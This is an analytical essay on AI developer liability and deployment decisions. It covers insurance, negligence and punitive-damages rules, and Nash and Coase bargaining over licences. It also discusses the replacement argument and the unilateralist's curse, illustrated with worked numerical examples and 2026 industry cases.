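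To assess whether the leading AI developers are judgment-proof, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt them. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay and that many start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and thought Anthropic might be able to raise the money if its investors remained confident. Those estimates are now out of date. He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, but by late November 2026 it was worth around $1.3 trillion, so $20 billion would be about 1.5 per cent of its value.

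Trout concluded, to his surprise, that limited assets were a smaller problem for the industry than the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that benefits rivals who didn't pay for it. But he chose the $20 billion figure because it was roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and a disaster could be far larger. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer's market value is also a poor guide to what it could pay after an accident on that scale, because its shares would probably collapse.

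Victims can also go uncompensated because nobody can prove who caused the harm. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the blame might lie with the criminals, the hospital for running old software, the company that wrote that software, or the AI developer. The developer may also hold the only useful records. If victims could prove the developer's role in only one of every four accidents, its expected damages per accident would fall from $1 billion to $250 million, and its break-even probability would rise from 5 to 20 per cent.

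Harm spread thinly has a similar effect. A $20 billion loss divided among 40 million people is $500 each, and few people would hire a lawyer over that amount. A class action can combine small claims, but some losses are too indirect even for that. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover in this way after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone who lost a job in such a slowdown would have little hope of recovering the wages from an AI developer.

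Outsiders can also gain from a deployment, which raises society's break-even point. Suppose the model in the example also found software flaws, and fixing them was worth $120 million to people who never bought it. Society's gain would then be $200 million and its break-even point 1 per cent. The developer, whose break-even point is 5 per cent, would still be too willing to go ahead, but by much less.

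### How widely should a company deploy?

A company also has to decide how much to use a model, and outside losses affect that choice as well. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a business that adopts AI, such as a bank. It chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). It takes as given the AI's capability (θ), its own readiness to use AI productively (μ) and the severity of a breach (λ). Its profit is:

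(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The business gains (θ + μ)α from AI and pays α²/2 to reorganise work around it, a cost that grows faster than deployment. The probability of a breach, shown in square brackets, rises with deployment and falls with security spending. It multiplies the damage, λαθ. In this model, more capable AI does more damage because businesses give it wide access to their data and systems before they have learned to contain it.

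When λθ is above 1, security is worth paying for, and the most profitable level of deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). Choi accounts for outsiders by multiplying the damage by (1 + e), where e is what outsiders lose for each dollar the business loses. The best level for society is then θ + μ + 1 − 2√((1 + e)λθ), which is lower than the most profitable level whenever outsiders lose anything.

That result assumes someone can also make the business spend the right amount on security. A regulator that can only limit deployment has to set a stricter limit, θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ), because the business will still protect itself only against its own losses. Choi works through four industries, with θ and μ both set at 2. The table adds results from his formula for the case where society also sets security spending. Deployment is an index, so its values are meaningful only when compared with each other.

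| Industry | λ | e | Most profitable deployment | Best for society, with security set too | Best for society, limiting deployment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 0.3 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.84 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Choi finds that better AI can be a reason to deploy less. For the business, this happens when λ is above 1 and capability is below λ, because each improvement then adds more to the cost of security than to productivity. For society, which also bears the outside losses, it happens whenever capability is below (1 + e)λ. The bank in the table has a turning point of 1.25, so at a capability of 2 it would respond to a better model by deploying more. Society's turning point is 2.5, so the best level of deployment for society would fall.

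These figures illustrate the model and don't measure any industry. Choi scaled λ from average breach costs, assumed the values of e, and left out competition. The paradox disappears if businesses limit what their AI can reach, so he prefers rules on access and containment to limits on deployment, which he treats as a fallback.

Choi's values for e may be too low for a frontier developer. In the invented deal, the developer pays $1 billion and others bear the remaining $19 billion, so e would be 19, compared with 1.5 for the riskiest industry he considers.

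### Why unpaid harm leads to less checking

A developer can reduce the probability of an accident, which has been treated as fixed so far. Suppose that $20 million of extra testing would cut the risk in the invented deal from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Expected harm would fall by $160 million, and the deal would go from a $120 million loss for society to a $20 million gain. But the developer's own expected damages would fall by only $8 million, so the testing would leave it $12 million worse off, and society would lose a deal that could have been worth having.

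Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe this problem in a model of firms that use AI agents. Each firm chooses a budget for checking the agents' work, B, that minimises:

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L

C(B) is the cost of checking, L is the amount of work the agents do, and s(B) is the share of that work the firm can verify. How closely the agents follow human intentions is measured by τ. The firm's liability, ℓ, is how much of the risk from unverified work it bears through lawsuits, insurance premiums or damage to its reputation.

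The firm checks more when its liability is higher or its agents do more work, and less when it believes its agents are well aligned. If it has no liability, it has no reason to check and spends only the minimum. Competition makes this worse when buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, because a firm that skips the checks can charge less. Checking also produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use for free. A firm might try to save money by having one AI system check another, but if both systems miss the same problems, the results will look better than they are.

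This theory has no data behind it, and Catalini and colleagues only sketch the section on over-deployment. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is unknown. No court had ordered OpenAI to pay anything when it made its pauses in August 2026, which suggests that liability in this broad sense is well above zero for a famous company, though a little-known firm has less reputation to lose.

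### Ways to make developers pay

#### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. US courts can test this with the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a further precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. In the example, $20 million of testing would prevent $160 million of expected harm, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent.

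That would persuade a developer that could pay for the whole accident to run the tests, because skipping them would cost it $200 million in expected damages. The developer in the example would expect to pay only $10 million, so it would save money by being negligent.

Negligence liability can also fail to deter a harmful deal when the developer is careful. Suppose that no affordable precaution could bring the risk below 1 per cent. A developer that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing after an accident, so it would go ahead with a deal that costs society $120 million. Strict liability, under which a developer pays however careful it was, would deter a company that can afford the damages. It makes no difference to the developer with $1 billion, which still expects to gain $40 million.

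Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, which would be difficult against a company that understands its model far better than they do. Trout favours a no-fault rule, possibly one that places all liability on one party, because he thinks it would work best with insurance.

#### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in disaster. This would charge developers for the risk of a disaster while they still have money to pay.

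In the invented deal, an accident with a 1 per cent chance of happening would leave $19 billion of harm unpaid by the developer, or $190 million on average. Suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance of a warning incident that does $10 million of harm. If the court added $950 million to the damages for that incident, the developer's expected payment would rise by the missing $190 million, and it could just afford the bill. Such a rule might apply to an incident like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, if a court decided that it could have gone much worse.

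The main difficulty is calculating the $950 million. A court would need to know how likely the disaster was, and developers and their reviewers can't yet agree on that. US law is another obstacle. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, while this one would be 95 times. A developer facing such a penalty would also have a strong reason to hide its near misses, so the rule would need compulsory incident reporting. Some disasters may also come without a warning incident.

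#### Compulsory insurance

If the law required the developer to insure against the full $20 billion, the developer would have to pay for the risk in advance. At a 1 per cent risk, a fair premium would be $200 million. That is more than the deal is worth to the developer and its customers together, so they would drop the deal. The extra testing would cut the premium to $40 million. Testing and insurance would then cost $60 million, and the deal could go ahead if the customers paid somewhat more.

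Insurers would struggle to offer that policy. Trout found that the largest commercial policies cover a few billion dollars each, and that even a company with several probably can't get more than $20 billion of cover in total. Trout and colleagues think AI cover worth billions of dollars is possible by 2030 if insurers work together. For the largest disasters, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens) and government support. Catalini and colleagues also want financial guarantees from developers, but warn that private capital may be unable to insure the wider effects of near-human-level AI.

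Insurers also need to estimate the risk. *Operational Agency* (2026) expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, from broad, expensive policies to specialised ones that reward particular security measures. Trout and colleagues are less optimistic about waiting for claims data, because the length of task AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so past losses soon stop being a guide to future ones. They want insurers to price policies partly on current safety tests. Those tests have the weaknesses described earlier, but an insurer at least loses money if it trusts a result that understates the risk.

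Insurance can make a company less careful, since someone else pays for its accidents. Insurers try to prevent this by making the customer pay part of each loss, inspecting its precautions and charging more if they are poor. Sometimes this works very well. In 1894, for example, US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, which still tests electrical products for safety. In other industries, insurers have undercharged to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

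Trout therefore wants an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages a specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which would give each developer a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. He would stop developers from meeting the requirement with an insurer they own themselves, because the company would still bear the risk. Trout and several of his 2026 co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so they have a commercial interest in more AI insurance, but his objection to self-owned insurers is sound regardless.

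#### What insurers now exclude

Compulsory cover would extend insurance for AI risk, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Most AI risk still falls under ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't reflect it, which insurers call "silent coverage". In November 2025 an insurance trade site reported that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI.

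Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude some losses for now, including those caused by a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. Three suppliers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

Catastrophes were already mostly uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failure. These are among the disasters that the developers' frameworks are meant to prevent.

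When an insurance policy excludes a risk, the company that bought the policy bears that risk itself. This may make a company with assets more careful, but if the company has few, the risk passes to the people it could harm. The current exclusions therefore probably restrain established businesses more than the start-ups least able to pay for the damage from an accident.

### Does liability deter useful deployments?

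*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* warns that relying on liability alone can make companies too cautious, especially with a new technology whose risks are uncertain. The developer in the example would be too cautious if it had to pay the full $20 billion. Its break-even point would be 0.25 per cent, below society's 0.4 per cent, because it would bear all the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

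The developer could capture some of the benefit to customers by charging them more, but it can't charge outsiders. In the version of the example where outsiders gain $120 million from repaired software, a deployment with a 0.5 per cent risk would be worth $100 million to society. But a fully liable developer would expect to lose $50 million, or $20 million if it captured the customers' whole gain.

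Excusing the developer from paying for the harm would be a poor solution, because it would encourage risky deployments as much as useful ones. A government could instead pay for the public benefit, for instance by buying the flaw-finding service for hospitals and water companies. Liability also does little to stop deployments that are fairly safe. At a 0.1 per cent risk, the developer would expect to pay $20 million in damages and still make $30 million.

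The objection is stronger against unpredictable liability. A single court ruling can change what counts as reasonable care for a whole industry, and a company that can't estimate its liability may hold back a product that is safe enough. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. Clear safety standards and affordable insurance would help those businesses more than immunity from lawsuits would, because immunity doesn't reduce the losses a business suffers from errors.

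Liability can also shift risky work to companies that are less able to pay for the harm they cause. It most deters companies with the most to lose, so a start-up with little money may take on a deployment that a rich developer turned down. This is the best argument for combining liability with compulsory insurance.

### Can a developer use society's break-even point voluntarily?

Without waiting for a law, a developer could estimate its profit, its customers' gain and the total harm, including harm to people who could never sue. It would then compare the top of its range for the accident risk with society's break-even point, the risk at which the expected harm equals the combined gains. If its experts put the risk between 0.1 and 1 per cent and the break-even point is 0.4 per cent, it would refuse the deal, or add safeguards until the top of the range fell below 0.4 per cent. To make employees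 take this seriously, it could charge the expected harm to the product team's budget and assign the estimate to people whose pay doesn't depend on sales.

The estimates would be as rough as those behind any numerical risk limit, but the developer already guesses at the risk when it decides on a deal, usually without stating the guess.

Investors may resist because they would pay for the caution and outsiders would benefit. At a 1 per cent risk, the developer in the example would give up an expected $40 million by refusing. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they would not bear the $19 billion that the developer can't pay. If the developer refuses, a rival might accept the deal.

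Some shareholders still have a reason to care about harm to outsiders, because index funds that hold Anthropic's shares also hold banks, retailers and hospital companies that an accident could damage. A fund that owned the same percentage of every listed company would lose from the hypothetical deal if more than about a fifth of the expected $200 million of harm fell on listed companies, leaving aside the customers' gain. A founder or early investor with most of their wealth in the developer would still gain.

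Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This gives directors some protection if they turn down a profitable deal because it might harm others. It does less to make them refuse, because the people an accident would hurt cannot sue to enforce the public purpose, though shareholders can.

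## Why can a licence that suits both parties still be harmful?

A deal can suit both the developer and its customer and still do more harm to society than the two of them gain. How much each gains depends on the price they negotiate. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) provides the standard theory of how two parties settle on a price. One can use it to work out how much a developer would have to care about outsiders to refuse the deal.

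### How the parties settle on a price

Suppose a licence is worth $120 million to a customer and costs the developer $20 million to provide, and neither has another deal available. Signing gains them $100 million between them. Any price between $20 million and $120 million would suit both, so the theory has to explain which price they choose.

Nash measures each side's gain over its outside option and asks what two rational people of equal bargaining skill would agree on. He assumes that they would not settle for an agreement if another made both of them better off, that they would gain equally if their positions were identical, and that ruling out options they would not have chosen anyway would make no difference. He proves that these conditions lead to the agreement with the largest product of the two gains. At a price of $80 million, the developer gains $60 million and the customer $40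 million, so the product is 2,400. At $70 million, each gains $50 million and the product is 2,500, the highest at any price. Whenever the parties can pay each other, they split the total gain equally.

Real negotiations often divide the gain less evenly. A developer with the only suitable model might take 80 per cent of it, which would put the price at $100 million. Nash also assumes that neither side can hurt the other without its consent, but the Pentagon could hurt Anthropic. If the customer in the example could respond to a refusal by imposing a $40 million loss on the developer, at no cost to itself, an equal split would lower the price from $70 million to $50 million.

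Now suppose the licence also causes an expected $150 million of harm to outsiders, which neither party considers. The price is still $70 million and each side still gains $50 million, but the deal produces a net loss of $50 million once the harm to outsiders is included.

### How much would the developer have to care?

A developer may treat a fraction w of the harm as its own cost, because of conscience, reputation or the damages it expects to pay. In millions of dollars, the licence then costs the developer 20 + 150w, the joint gain falls to 100 − 150w, and an equal split sets the price at 70 + 75w. If w exceeds two thirds, the joint gain is negative and the developer refuses the deal.

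Suppose the developer could instead use the same computers for a harmless deal worth $30 million to it. It now refuses the licence if 100 − 150w is below 30, which means w is above about 0.47. A good alternative can therefore lead a developer with weaker scruples to refuse.

The alternative's effect on the price is less obvious. One common method treats the $30 million as what the developer gets if talks fail and splits the remaining $70 million equally, for a price of $85 million. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, consider this naive. They predict that an alternative affects the deal only if the bargainer would otherwise take it, and that prediction did well in their experiment. A developer that ignores the harm already expects $50 million from this customer, so it would not leave for $30 million, and the price stays at $70 million. The choice of method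 changes the price but not when the developer leaves.

The prices below follow the method of Binmore and colleagues.

| Share of the harm the developer counts (w) | Price with no alternative | Price with a $30 million alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $70 million | $70 million |
| 0.2 | $85 million | $85 million |
| 0.4 | $100 million | $110 million |
| 0.5 | $107.5 million | No deal |
| 0.7 | No deal | No deal |

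The customer's scruples also matter. If the developer counted 40 per cent of the harm and the customer another 30 per cent, the deal would collapse even with no alternative, because together they would be counting more than two thirds of the harm.

### Why a higher price doesn't cure the harm

A developer that counts half the harm and has no alternative still signs the licence, but charges $107.5 million instead of $70 million. The customer pays $37.5 million more, while outsiders face the same expected harm and receive nothing. Unlike a miner on danger money, who takes the risk himself, the developer is paid extra for a risk that falls on other people.

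Even at $120 million, the most the customer would pay, the developer's profit would be $100 million, $50 million less than it would need to compensate the outsiders. If the expected harm were $60 million, the parties could compensate the outsiders in full and still share $40 million, but the outsiders would still be worse off unless someone paid them.

A higher price reduces the harm only when it changes what the parties do. The developer might spend the extra money on safeguards, or charge for each use so that the customer uses the model less. A larger flat fee on its own gives the customer no reason to cut back.

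### Why outsiders rarely pay to stop a deal

Outsiders who stand to lose $150 million could in principle offer the developer and the customer $125 million to drop the licence. If they split the money equally, each would get $62.5 million, more than the $50 million it would gain by signing, and the outsiders would save $25 million.

Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) made this kind of bargain famous with the example of a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, he has to pay the farmer $3 for keeping it. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns him enough to cover the $3 along with his other costs, so the law determines who pays whom but doesn't change the size of the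 herd.

The licence would fail under either rule. If the developer needed the outsiders' permission, it would have to pay them $150 million in compensation, which is more than the $100 million gain. If it didn't need permission, the outsiders would pay it to drop the licence.

Coase also stressed that preventing a harm to one party can hurt another, as protecting the farmer hurts the rancher. Sometimes the people at risk can protect themselves more cheaply. In his example, fencing the farmer's land would cost $9 a year. Suppose hospitals and water companies could prevent the whole $150 million of harm by spending $30 million on repairs to old software. The best result would be to make the repairs and sign the licence, for a net gain of $70 million that would be lost if the developer refused.

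But the argument depends on clear legal rights and free bargaining, and Coase himself called free bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". Somebody has to find the people concerned, tell them about the deal, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. With an AI licence, almost all of these steps go wrong:

- Outsiders seldom hear about a confidential contract before the parties sign it, and nobody knows in advance which hospital an attacker will choose.
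- Harm spread thinly over many people discourages bargaining as it does lawsuits, and each person would also prefer to let the others pay.
- People who will be harmed years later may not know they are at risk, and some of them have not been born.
- A developer that took money to turn down one customer could sign with another the following week.

The developer might even propose deals just to be paid for dropping them. Coase noticed that a rancher could enlarge his herd for the same reason, but thought this would end once the neighbours reached an agreement. A developer with thousands of possible customers could keep proposing such deals for much longer.

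Coase accepted that government regulation might work better than bargaining when a nuisance such as smoke affects many people, though he warned that regulation is also costly and that doing nothing is sometimes best. A government can also bargain on its citizens' behalf by paying a seller not to sell, as the United States did with Ukraine in the 1990s.

### When a seller earns more by not selling

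After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with 176 intercontinental nuclear missiles. By one estimate, keeping a working arsenal would have cost it more than $5 billion a year. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid, $350 million for dismantling and another $200 million from President Clinton, and Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt.

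In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) set out to explain why a seller might collect money from countries that get nothing. In their model, one seller has a single item and several possible buyers. A buyer that doesn't get the item suffers a loss that depends on who does. Buyers can refuse to take part, but refusing doesn't protect them from the loss.

The seller announces its rules in advance and sticks to them. If every buyer takes part, the seller chooses whether to sell. If one buyer refuses to take part, the item goes to whichever rival that buyer fears most. Each buyer will therefore pay up to its worst possible loss to stop any rival from getting the item.

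Suppose three buyers each value the item at $100 million, and each loses $60 million if another gets it. If the seller sells, the winner will pay $160 million, because it gains $100 million and avoids losing $60 million. The others pay nothing, since they suffer the loss anyway. If the seller keeps the item, all three pay $60 million for that protection:

revenue from selling = $100 million + $60 million = $160 million

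revenue from not selling = 3 × $60 million = $180 million

The formulas of Jehiel and colleagues give the same answer, apart from a tiny discount that makes each buyer strictly prefer to take part. The seller earns more by not selling whenever a sale would cost the losing buyers more in total than the item is worth to the winner. Here the losing buyers would lose $120 million in total, and the item is worth $100 million to the winner. If each losing buyer would lose only $40 million, the seller would earn $140 million by selling and $120 million by not selling.

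Each buyer ends up $60 million worse off under either plan than if the seller had never appeared. The buyers would do better to boycott the seller together, but if the others stayed away, any one of them could gain by buying the item for slightly less than it was worth. Jehiel and colleagues find that such a boycott fails unless the buyers can pay one another to keep to it.

They also consider a seller that doesn't know how much harm each buyer would do. It has to rely on the average, so it may sell to a dangerous buyer or turn away a harmless one. In one example with two buyers, values and harms are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The fear of losing raises the seller's minimum price from 0.5 to 0.75, which cuts the chance of a sale from 75 to about 44 per cent.

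### Does this work for powerful AI?

Some customers would have good reason to pay a developer not to license a model to someone else. A bank might fear a rival with exclusive access to a better trading model, and a government might fear a hostile state with a strong hacking model. They could also offer concessions instead of money, as the United States did when it lifted an embargo on satellite exports in return for China's agreement not to sell certain missiles to Arab countries.

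Refusing a customer may also cost a developer less than the value of the lost contract. Suppose a spyware company offers $100 million for a licence, but the developer's other customers fear the spyware and would withdraw $120 million of business if the developer accepted. Even a developer that cared only about profit would be better off refusing.

That reasoning works because the people who fear the sale are also buyers. If two of the three buyers in the example were patients or small businesses who could not bid, they would still lose $120 million between them. But the seller would earn up to $100 million by selling and nothing by refusing, so it would sell. Jehiel and colleagues count only the seller and the buyers when judging whether an outcome is efficient.

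Bidders may also fear a sale that would benefit the public. Suppose the bidders are three banks, and each would lose $60 million if a rival bought the technology and used it to offer cheaper loans. Borrowers would benefit from the sale, but the banks would pay the developer to keep the technology off the market. The amount rivals will pay to prevent a sale is therefore a poor guide to whether the sale is dangerous.

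A developer would also find it hard to commit to not selling. Ukraine could destroy its missiles to prove that it would not sell them. If a developer deleted a model's weights, outsiders would struggle to confirm that no copy survived, and the developer's staff would still know how to train another. Once it had collected $180 million for not selling, the developer would be tempted to sell anyway. Its original threat to sell might not be believable either, because few developers would hand a dangerous model to a buyer's worst enemy, and the law would often forbid it.

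A licence can also cause harm if the buyer breaks its promises, as governments sometimes do. In December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect Ukraine's borders, and Russia broke that pledge when it annexed Crimea in 2014.

The model also covers only a single item that one buyer can own. A developer can sell hosted access to thousands of customers at once, so a company that fears its rival's access can often buy access too. Paying the developer not to sell makes most sense for an exclusive licence or a transfer of weights to one customer.

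### What bargaining does to safety spending

The licence example treats the harm as fixed, but developers and their customers can both spend money to reduce it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies how bargaining over fees affects that spending. In its model, one provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot saves money but sometimes causes trouble, for example by giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency, rather than the provider, then pays the fine or suffers the reputational damage.

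The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. It then negotiates a fee with each firm separately, and each pair splits its gain in the way Nash described, according to bargaining power, while taking the other fees as given. Finally, the firms add safety training of their own and decide how much to sell. A firm's accident cost per unit sold is:

b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the firm collects, and n is the provider's amount, including the safety already built into the model. The provider's data is less suited to the firm's task, so ρ is below 1. The cost of accidents to the firm is b, and β is how quickly extra data reduces accidents.

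Each firm aims for a certain level of safety and adds whatever the provider leaves out. It aims higher than would be best for the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower accident costs takes sales from its rivals. Tsoy's formulas imply that with five firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), a firm that cuts its own costs gains about 3.7 times as much as the industry as a whole does from that cut. But competition also reduces profits, and adding more firms lowers the level of safety each one aims for.

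The provider may spend too little on safety. Suppose it could make its model safer for $30 million and save the firms $40 million in total. It would have to spend the money before negotiating fees, and splitting the savings equally with each firm would then give it only $20 million. It therefore decides against the work, although the firms would have been willing to cover the cost between them. If the firms are doing their own safety work, they fill the gap and the chatbots end up just as safe, but the total cost is higher because each firm repeats work the provider could have done once. Otherwise, the chatbots are less safe. A minimum safety standard would raise safety spending in this economic model, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

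Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees. The $120 million licence works the same way. Suppose one of the parties must pay for 30 per cent of the expected harm, or $45 million. The price is $92.5 million if the developer is liable and $47.5 million if the customer is. Either way, each side gains $27.5 million, so they still sign. To stop the deal, a court or legislature would have to make the two parties together bear more of the harm.

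According to Tsoy, rival providers and freely available models also mainly affect the fees, because they improve what a firm can get without a deal but do not change the value of extra safety. This assumes that firms cannot switch providers too easily. If they could, price competition would leave the providers with no profit.

These results are purely theoretical, and Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and that AI does not let one of them drive out the others. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. As in the model by Catalini and colleagues, firms that pay nothing for accidents have no reason to spend extra on safety. In Tsoy's model, the provider then has no reason to do so either.

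## Does refusing help if a competitor will accept?

If a rival will sell the customer a similar model next month, a developer that refuses may lose the contract and protect nobody. Politicians defend arms sales to brutal regimes in the same way, by saying that the sale leaves the victims no worse off than they would have been without it. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. For an AI deal, its force depends on how likely a replacement is and how much harm the replacement would do:

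harm prevented = harm expected from one's own deal − (chance of replacement × harm expected from the replacement)

The hypothetical deal with a 1 per cent chance of a $20 billion accident has an expected harm of $200 million. How much refusing it would achieve depends heavily on which competitor would accept it instead.

| Who might replace the developer | Chance of replacement | Harm expected from the replacement | Harm prevented by refusing |
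|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone has a comparable model | 10% | $200 million | $180 million |
| A rival with equal safeguards | 90% | $200 million | $20 million |
| A rival with a weaker model or better safeguards | 90% | $100 million | $110 million |
| A rival with worse safeguards | 90% | $300 million | −$70 million |

Refusing leaves outsiders worse off if the competitor is the careless rival. This is true whenever the probability that the rival takes the deal is greater than the expected harm from the developer accepting it divided by the expected harm from the rival accepting it, which is two thirds in this example. If the competitor is instead the rival with the weaker model, refusing prevents more than half the harm, even though that rival is almost certain to take the deal.

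Replacing a supplier also takes time. Suppose a customer has a two-year project and needs six months to install a rival's model. Even if the replacement is certain and equally risky, it exposes outsiders for only three quarters of the project, so refusing prevents a quarter of the harm, or $50 million. If the customer would have used both models together, the rival's model doesn't replace the developer's, and refusing prevents all the harm the developer's model would have added.

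Developers have to guess how willing and how careless their rivals are, and a sales team that wants a contract can easily overestimate both. But the chance that some rival will accept can be high even when every rival is reluctant. If seven other companies could take the contract and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.5⁷, or more than 99 per cent.

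### Is it wrong to do what someone else would have done?

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who badly needs work and can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George objects to the research, but if he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the special responsibility people have for their own actions.

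Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined excuses such as "someone else will do it." He observed that most people don't take this excuse very seriously, yet it is hard to answer for anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences. He distinguished it from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example of the second excuse, a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager notices the loss of one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover's principle of divisibility, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) covers, holds each bandit responsible for his share of the harm.

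That principle applies to a developer whose release adds slightly to a large shared risk. It doesn't settle cases where a competitor would do all of the harm anyway.

Consequentialism, the view that results determine whether an act is right, seems unable to condemn an act that changes nothing, even if many such acts together do great damage. Kagan (2011) addresses this problem in *Do I Make a Difference?* by counting the chance that an act will make a difference. On this approach, if there is a 90 per cent chance that an equally risky rival would replace a developer, the developer should discount the harm by 90 per cent. If the harm would be catastrophic, the remaining 10 per cent may still be reason enough to refuse.

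Another reply is that a developer who accepts the deal would be complicit in the harm that results, just as a getaway driver shares the blame for a robbery even if the gang had a second driver waiting. Christensen also argues that a seller who arms an oppressive regime harms its victims by showing them how little he thinks of them, and that another seller's willingness to do the same adds to this harm rather than cancelling it.

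A developer can be right to refuse a harmful deal even if refusing prevents no harm, because accepting would make it complicit. This argument is less convincing when refusing would make things worse, since the additional people harmed would not benefit from the developer's refusal to take part. But a developer that accepts a deal to keep it from a worse rival should be able to show what it does better, such as monitoring for misuse that the rival would ignore, because otherwise any supplier could use the same excuse.

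Refusing may also change what other suppliers do, so the chance that one of them will take the deal isn't fixed. Glover thought that "acts of moral independence" reduce social pressure and make people less deferential to the powerful. Amodei makes a more commercial version of this argument, the "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy safety practices that attract recruits. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

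thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. That is a bad exchange if even the most careful company isn't careful enough. Refusing a contract can also tempt other suppliers, because a customer with fewer alternatives will pay them more.

### The suppliers that took the Pentagon's work

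The replacement argument was about as strong as it could be when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause. According to Hegseth, no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight companies, including Google, on classified systems. It could use another model for lawful surveillance that Anthropic opposed. Anthropic's refusal probably gave people outside the deal no more than a six-month delay, the time the Pentagon allowed itself to replace Claude.

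Each of the eight companies could say that refusing would have changed little because seven others were available. That may have been true of each company, but if all eight had insisted on Anthropic's two exclusions, the Pentagon would have had to negotiate or do without their models. A supplier that agreed with the government that elected officials should set the limits on military AI could also defend its decision without arguing that it was replaceable, because it wouldn't think it was complicit in anything wrong.

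Anthropic's example doesn't seem to have persuaded many suppliers, and the Pentagon gave them a strong reason not to follow it by punishing Anthropic. The example may have had more influence on lawmakers such as Senator Warner, who wanted binding rules.

### Why the most optimistic developer decides

A rival may also release a harmful model because it wrongly expects the release to do good. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse. When several people could each take an action alone, and each judges separately whether it would do good, one overoptimistic person is enough to make it happen.

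Suppose five developers are considering a harmful release, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent, even if none of them is reckless. If three of the five had to agree before anyone could release, the chance of release would fall below 1 per cent. But if they all relied on the same test, they would all be wrong together, and the chance would be 10 per cent even with this rule.

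A developer that alone thinks a release is safe should doubt its own judgement. Suppose five developers independently assess a release that is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and each judges correctly nine times in ten. A developer whose tests indicate that the release is safe can be 90 per cent confident that it is. Then it learns that the other four judged the release harmful. The chance of this split is 6.6 per cent (0.1 × 0.9⁴) if the release is harmful and 0.009 per cent (0.9 × 0.1⁴) if it is safe, so the odds are 729 to 1 that it is harmful.

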